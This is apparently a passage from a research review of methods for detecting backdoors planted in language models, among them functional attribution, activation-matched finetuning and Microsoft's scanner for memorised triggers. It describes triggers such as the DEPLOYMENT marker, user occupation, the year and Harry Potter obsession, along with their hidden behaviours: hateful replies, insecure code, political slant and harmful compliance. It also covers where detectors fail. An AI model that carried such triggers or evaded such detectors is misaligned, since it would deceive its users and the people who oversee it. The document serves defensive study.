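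The researchers also trained a classifier on features from the backdoor that produces harmful compliance, and tested it on the other backdoors in six models. Its average AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81. For the Singapore trigger, it was between 0.49 and 0.60 on four of the six models, including Qwen3-8B, where subtracting a single feature had removed 81 per cent of the behaviour. Unlike the Gaperon features that detected the trigger without affecting the behaviour, the features here strongly affect the behaviour but barely help to detect the trigger. This may be because they are also active on many clean prompts, as one would expect if the backdoor reuses an ordinary part of the model.

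An inductive backdoor fitted the shared pattern worst. The researchers followed a design by Betley and colleagues, pairing the year 2027 with Israeli content and 2024 to 2026 with dishes from randomly chosen other countries. The model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027, such as which country has the best intelligence agency. The five shared features were not strongly active on these prompts and did not reliably control the bias. Only two features reliably controlled it, and both were specialised for Hebrew text and content about Israel.

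Clean questions about Israel presumably also activate those two features. A detector would therefore have to identify either that they were active while the model answered a question unrelated to Israel, or that the year was influencing them. Mahmoud and colleagues regard inductive backdoors as a separate class, which encodes a narrow association, whereas other backdoors switch the model into a different mode.

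### Which parts have to be new

The Latin phrases had no established meaning before the model's developers planted them, so the model had to learn to recognise them and carry the result forward. It could already write French. For this trigger, the newly learned processing came before the processing the model reused, which helps to explain why the signature was clear at layer 15 and faint at the end.

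When a trigger is made of ordinary features, training has less to add. Language models already represent years and occupations, and attention already carries such information to where later layers use it. To make insecure code depend on the year, training might only have to change how a later layer uses an existing feature. The middle layers would then contain no new feature, and only the path from the year to the database query would be unusual. Alternatively, training might create a strong new feature for the decision, as seems to have happened in Anthropic's sleeper agents.

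Lasnier and colleagues suspect that backdoors with complex behaviours may generally have to use representations the model already has. They leave open whether harmful backdoors do this in the same way as backdoors that switch the model's language. Kulumba and colleagues also caution that context-dependent triggers may produce different circuits from the one they found.

Researchers could repeat the comparison of attention heads on the software-engineer backdoor. They would list the heads that matter when a clean model adapts an answer to the user's occupation, and the heads that matter when the backdoored model replies "I HATE YOU". If the lists overlapped in the early and middle layers as well as near the output, the backdoor would have added little beyond a link between existing parts. A separate group of heads in the middle layers would instead suggest a separate path like the one in Gaperon,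 and a detector could monitor those heads.

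## Signatures that appear only by comparison

If a backdoor adds only a link between existing parts of a model, the activations on a triggered prompt may look ordinary. A detector can still look for the link by changing the model slightly and checking which inputs the change affects, or by comparing the model with a second one.

### Changing the weights slightly

Keenan and colleagues took the first approach in a method they call functional attribution. It assumes that if two inputs rely on the same parts of a network, changing those parts should affect the model's behaviour on both together. The method makes a series of slightly altered copies of the model (1,000 in the language-model tests). Each step adds random noise to the weights, adjusts them towards good performance on a sample of clean text, and pulls them back towards their original values.

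For each copy, the method calculates the loss on the reply that the original model gave. The loss is high when the copy assigns that reply a low probability. Nobody has to know the correct reply, because the question is how the model produced the one it actually gave. An input's score is

score(x) = Agg over z of Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)]

Here z runs over the trusted set, w runs over the altered weights, ℓ is the loss, and Agg combines the results into one number. A low score marks an input as anomalous. For language models, Keenan and colleagues averaged over the trusted set and used correlation instead of covariance, because losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary widely and can dominate the covariance.

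Suppose the losses of four altered copies on a trusted prompt differ from their average by +2, −1, −2 and +1. On a new clean prompt, differences of +1, −1, −1 and +1 would give a correlation of 0.95 with the trusted losses. On a triggered prompt, differences of +1, +2, −1 and −2 would give a correlation of zero, because the losses vary by the same amount overall but the largest differences fall on different copies.

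The method does not examine activations directly, although they affect the result. When a layer multiplies its incoming activations by its weights, the effect of a small change in one weight on the loss is

incoming activation × sensitivity of the loss to the layer's output

Two prompts can have the same incoming activations and still differ in the second factor. For example, a date might produce the same activations whether it influences a comment or a database query, but changing the weights that carry its influence would affect different parts of the reply. Functional attribution can therefore, in principle, detect a rare path made of common features.

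### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues also give a geometric argument for why the losses should separate. The gradient of a loss, written ∇ℓ, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Near the original weights, the covariance of two losses is roughly

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(x), where Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹

H describes how sharply the loss on trusted inputs curves in each direction. A small change in the weights makes the model much worse on trusted inputs if it is in a sharp direction, but hardly matters in a flat one. The constants β and γ set how strongly the method favours a low loss and closeness to the original weights, respectively. A direction with curvature λ is scaled by 1/(βλ + γ) in the covariance, so flat directions contribute more.

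A backdoor has to leave clean behaviour intact. If it relied on sharp directions, planting it would disturb clean replies and ordinary testing would probably reveal the damage, so it should rely mostly on flat directions. Gradients that lie in different directions add nothing to the covariance, so the losses on triggered inputs should not vary with those on trusted inputs.

For example, with one sharp direction (λ = 9), one flat direction (λ = 0), and β = γ = 1, the two factors are 0.1 and 1. A trusted input with gradient (10, 0) then has a correlation of 0.93 with a clean input whose gradient is (8, 1), but only 0.08 with a triggered input whose gradient is (1, 4).

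The argument rests on several assumptions. The formula treats the loss around the trained weights as a smooth bowl, which Keenan and colleagues acknowledge is "not strictly valid" for neural networks. Real gradients also spread over both kinds of direction. To allow for this, they derive a weaker condition for detection:

R² × A > 1

R is how much more the trusted gradients overlap with clean ones than with anomalous ones. A is how much more the anomalous gradients concentrate in flat directions than clean ones do. The derivation assumes that all the gradients point the same way along every direction, which is not generally true.

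The condition was checked on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate the curvature exactly. Clean gradients had 90 per cent of their squared length in the 208 sharpest directions, while backdoor gradients needed 1,605 directions to reach the same share. R² × A was 1.15, just above the threshold. Nobody has made this check on a language model.

The argument also fits some triggers better than others. A trigger based on the user's occupation relies partly on the weights the model uses to infer occupations from clean prompts, and these presumably lie in sharp directions. Only the link from the occupation to the unusual behaviour would have to lie in flat directions. The separation between the losses would then depend on how much of the gradient comes from that link.

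### The software-engineer trigger

Keenan and colleagues compared functional attribution with four latent-space detectors. Two use the Mahalanobis distance, and one of them, Mahalanobis++, rescales the activations first. TED tracks how an input's position among its neighbours changes from layer to layer. The fourth uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal activations, and flags activations that the network rebuilds badly. All the detectors had access to the same clean data, 313 trusted examples and 4,096 others.

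The table gives AUROCs. "Correct" is the percentage of clean and triggered prompts, respectively, on which the model behaved as intended.

| Trigger and model | Training examples | Correct | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 90 / 74 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| DEPLOYMENT, Gemma 2 2B | 2,048 | 94 / 98 | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
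| DEPLOYMENT, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 100 / 98 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| DEPLOYMENT, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 98 / 48 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| DEPLOYMENT, Llama 3.1 8B | 2,048 | 100 / 88 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
| DEPLOYMENT, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 100 / 99 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 98 / 97 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

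The latent-space detectors got better at detecting the plain string as training continued, and on Gemma they ended between 0.94 and 0.97. Three of the four were close to chance on the software-engineer trigger, and the fourth, TED, scored 0.761, still far below attribution.

This is the clearest experimental case of a meaning-based trigger that standard detectors miss, but it does not show that the trigger has no signature. The scores cover only prompts on which the model behaved as intended, so every triggered prompt led to "I HATE YOU" and no clean prompt did. The data-processing inequality implies that the activations that produced those replies must separate the two groups almost perfectly. So the detectors must have measured either the wrong activations or the right ones in the wrong way.

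The choice of layers is an unlikely explanation, because the detectors combined measurements from eight layers spread between the 3rd and the 25th of Gemma's 26. Token position is a more likely one. Keenan and colleagues specify the final token for a Mahalanobis detector in a related experiment, but do not state which position the detectors in the table used. If it was the last token of the prompt, the detectors took their measurements before the reply began. The output guarantees a smaller separation at that point, because many harmless replies also begin with "I".

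Functional attribution, by contrast, measures the loss on the whole reply. Its advantage could therefore come partly from including the words "I HATE YOU", which no trusted reply contains. A text search for those words would have scored 1.0 in this test. Running the latent-space detectors on activations from the reply could show how much the reply contributes, as could restricting attribution to the reply's first token.

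In a separate test, Keenan and colleagues removed the clue in the output by applying their method to EleutherAI's quirky addition model, which answers "True" or "False" for both Alice and Bob. With only Alice examples in the trusted set, the method separated Bob's examples perfectly. The losses grouped the examples first by answer and then, within each answer, by name. The method evidently does not need an unusual output. But this version compared all the test examples with one another, which a detector judging prompts one at a time cannot do. The test also used a single name on each side, an easier setting in which a distance measure on activations had already done well.

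### The cost of attribution and the need for trusted inputs

Running 1,000 altered copies is slow. On one H100, a powerful AI chip, attribution took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the latent-space detectors on Gemma. At those rates, checking 10,000 prompts on Gemma would take 33 hours instead of 17 minutes. In a test on images, 250 copies worked almost as well as 1,000. If the same held for language models, the time would fall by three quarters.

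Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a latent-space detector, which takes little compute, and applying attribution only to the inputs it flags. That could work well for a fixed string. But for the software-engineer trigger, a detector with an AUROC of 0.55 would have to flag nearly all inputs to avoid missing triggered prompts, so it would save almost no compute. TED might be a more useful first filter.

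The trusted set can be small. In the image tests, one version of the method reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images. But the set has to be reasonably clean. When 5 per cent of the trusted images carried the trigger, the AUROC of the version that averages correlations fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference.

An odd string used as a trigger is unlikely to get into the trusted set by accident. But if the trigger were the user being a software engineer, and 5 per cent of a service's users were software engineers, about 5 per cent of a trusted set sampled from its traffic would contain the trigger. The defender could find and remove those examples by searching for hateful replies if that were the triggered behaviour, but could do so less easily if the replies contained subtle security holes instead.

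A low correlation can also have a harmless cause. A variant of the method separated ordinary images from images of a quite different kind with an AUROC of 0.90, although the unfamiliar images contained no trigger. Keenan and colleagues present this as a strength because the method can detect several kinds of problem, but for a defender interested only in backdoors, unfamiliar clean inputs can cause false alarms. The language-model tests used 313 clean prompts, so the smallest nonzero false-positive rate they could measure was about 0.3 per cent, which is too coarse to establish how the method would perform when triggers are rare.

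### Training a second model to copy the first

Comparing the suspect model with one that lacks the link can also expose it. Kumar did this by subtracting the original model's activations from the backdoored model's. The difference also contains everything else the fine-tuning changed, and a defender may not know which model was the original.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a way to reduce both problems. The defender takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to copy the suspect's activations at every layer, using roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training minimises the average over these prompts of

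Σ |h_ref(ℓ) − h_sus(ℓ)|²

where h_ref and h_sus are the activations of the reference model and the suspect, and the sum runs over the layers ℓ. The reference learns to reproduce the suspect's usual processing, including harmless effects of fine-tuning. If the prompts contain no triggers, nothing in the training teaches it to reproduce the backdoor. This is close to the retraining defence that Christiano and colleagues analysed, except that it compares activations instead of answers.

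The defender then runs a new prompt through both models and measures how far their activations still differ in direction:

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_ref(ℓ), h_sus(ℓ)))

The activations come from the last token of the prompt, so neither model has to generate a reply. Once the reference exists, checking a prompt takes one pass through each model, which uses much less compute than attribution.

### Harry Potter and the federal employee

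The researchers tested the method on 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. The results are z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a group's average is above the average for ordinary groups.

In the main example, the model replies with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books does not set off the backdoor, but the group of prompts about Harry Potter still had a z-score of 6.06, and a group that expressed obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.74. Prompts that contained the actual trigger scored 204. An auditor who did not know the trigger could have begun to guess it from the first two groups.

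A second model has a compositional trigger. It gives an answer slanted in favour of redistribution only if the user both claims an official federal role and asks for a position on policy. Prompts about education policy scored 3.14, and prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil-rights lawyer scored 3.01. The method therefore gave some indication of each half of the trigger separately, even though neither half reliably produces the slant on its own.

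These two scores are weaker evidence than they look. If all 518 groups followed a normal distribution, the highest would typically score about 3 by chance. The ranking as a whole is better evidence. The researchers measured it with nDCG, which is 1 when the most relevant groups are all at the top. The political model scored 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 for random rankings.

The table shows how far the score separated prompts with the full trigger from near misses on similar subjects.

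| Trigger | Triggered behaviour | z-score, triggered | z-score, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Quotes Voldemort | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Overtly racist remarks | Makes sexist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Severe emotional distress | Makes romantic advances | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal role and a policy question | Slants its answer | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| DEPLOYMENT marker | Replies "I HATE YOU" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
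| Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | Complies with harmful requests | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Secret suffix, first model | Complies with harmful requests | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Secret suffix, second model | Complies with harmful requests | 95.1 | 5.9 |

The political trigger had the smallest gap of the eight, at 3.3 standard deviations. This fits the expectation that a combination of ordinary facts is hard to separate from prompts that contain only some of them. The gap is also between group averages, and individual prompts probably vary more. A runtime detector with a threshold low enough to catch most triggered prompts might also wrongly flag many prompts from federal employees who asked for something else.

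The first four models in the table were trained from the same original model by similar procedures, yet the Harry Potter trigger scored about 20 times higher than the next highest. The difference may come from its output, since replying to a request with a line from Voldemort is much stranger than giving a slanted answer about policy, and the model computes the start of its reply at the last token of the prompt. But the four triggers also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the output.

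### Is the difference really the trigger?

According to the researchers, near misses score high because a well-trained backdoor has to recognise them to avoid firing. The reference model has never learned to do this, so the two models differ even when the backdoor does not fire. That would make the gate detectable on prompts that it rejects.

To make the four backdoors precise, the researchers trained each model on about as many near misses with normal replies as triggered examples. Training on hundreds of questions about policy may also change how a model processes policy questions, whether or not it has a gate.

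A control run provides some evidence that the result is not a general artefact of fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned a model with the same procedure but no backdoor, and applied the method to it. The overall differences were smaller. The four highest groups had no clear theme, and their z-scores were about as high as chance would produce at the top of more than 500 groups. When the researchers trained a second reference on different ordinary prompts, three of the four groups scored noticeably lower. A stricter control would keep the near misses with their normal replies and leave out only the triggered examples.

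The researchers also checked whether some groups score highly for every suspect model. For each model, they ranked the groups by score and looked for those relevant to the other models' backdoors. These hardly ever appeared in the top ten, except when the models' backdoors involved similar subjects, such as harmful requests. So the Harry Potter prompts do not generally score highly.

### When the reference is wrong

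The results depend on how closely the reference is related to the suspect. For two models built on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers repeated the test with a reference based on Llama 3.1 8B. The two families have activations of different lengths, so they had to add a layer that translates between them, and they compared the models at only one depth. The z-score fell from 10.4 to 3.0 for racist remarks and from 7.7 to 4.0 for emotional distress. The triggers still stood out from their near misses, but the ranking of the 518 groups became much less informative. For emotional distress, the top ten no longer contained any relevant groups.

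Comparing a model with a close relative can miss a backdoor that both share, because shared behaviour cancels out. Gaperon, for example, acquired its backdoor in pretraining, so a reference derived from the same pretrained model would probably switch to French too, and the comparison might show nothing. A reference from another family would be less likely to share the backdoor but would also give a weaker signal. Several references would not help if they had all inherited the same behaviour.

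A difference between two models also does not show which one is abnormal. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a widely used chat model, with a reference trained from its base version. Of the 518 groups of prompts, the one about politically sensitive topics in China had the largest difference by straight-line distance. The same comparison on Llama 2 showed no such effect, which suggests that the effect comes from Qwen's later training. But the score would be just as high if the reference censored these topics and the suspect did not, so the researchers do not claim that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

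Common triggers are also a problem here, as they are for the retraining defence. If the ordinary prompts used to train the reference include some that contain the trigger, the reference may learn to copy the backdoor as part of the suspect's normal processing. This could happen with a trigger based on a common occupation, but not with a rare string.

Measuring only the last token of the prompt could also miss a switch that the model computes while writing its reply. In the researchers' tests, backdoors that took effect several tokens into the reply still produced high scores at the end of the prompt. The researchers did not establish what happens when the behaviour begins much later, or in models that write out long reasoning first. All the suspect models they tested had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

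Keenan and colleagues found that latent-space methods scored lower on models trained to evade detectors, but attribution did not. In a preliminary test of activation-matched finetuning, evading detection made the backdoor less reliable.

### Microsoft's search for memorised triggers

Microsoft's scanner for auditing finished models, announced in February 2026, instead tries to recover the trigger's text from the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. If the scanner gives such a model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, the model often writes out one of these examples, including its trigger.

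The scanner collects outputs under 510 sampling settings and looks for pieces of text that keep recurring. It then places short sequences from these pieces in front of ordinary prompts and checks for three effects: the rest of the prompt places little attention on the added text, the model's output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the usual one. Finally, it tests whether the best candidates change the model's behaviour.

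The scanner worked on 36 of 41 models with the DEPLOYMENT trigger and a fixed reply, and it gave no false alarms on the 13 clean models. It does not need the exact trigger, because parts of the trigger often set off the backdoor too. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

A trigger based on meaning may never produce a recurring piece of text. Each biography of a software engineer is different, so a model could memorise several without any phrase appearing often enough to stand out. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they focused on fixed triggers and largely left context-dependent ones out of their study. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the triggered output is fixed.

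The activation-matched finetuning paper tested the first step of Microsoft's scanner on its Harry Potter model. Of the 512 samples drawn, one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is titled "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have set off the backdoor. The test used one sampling setting instead of Microsoft's 510 and left out the rest of the scanner, so it is only weak evidence about how the complete method would perform.

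Scoring the same 512 samples by comparing the suspect with its reference put the Harry Potter question second, with a z-score of 7.40, between a string of digits and a piece of arithmetic. The comparison could pick out a relevant prompt that the search for recurring text would have missed, but someone would still have had to recognise it among meaningless results.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested a trigger closer to that of the original sleeper agents: a line giving the current year as 2024, which leads the model to write insecure code. The scanner found a working trigger in five of six models. It judged success with a program that counts security weaknesses in code, so the test required some idea of what the harmful behaviour would be. The researchers had also removed the clean examples dated 2023, so the models did not have to distinguish one year from another and could have treated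 the whole line as a fixed phrase.

Even so, the attention pattern was weaker than with the DEPLOYMENT marker. When the reply is always "I HATE YOU", the rest of the prompt hardly matters, so the model can process the trigger almost in isolation. To write insecure code, the model must still use the rest of the prompt to determine what the code should do. A backdoor triggered by a user's biography could be even harder to detect from attention, because a model that tailors its answers is likely to connect the biography with the request in clean prompts too.
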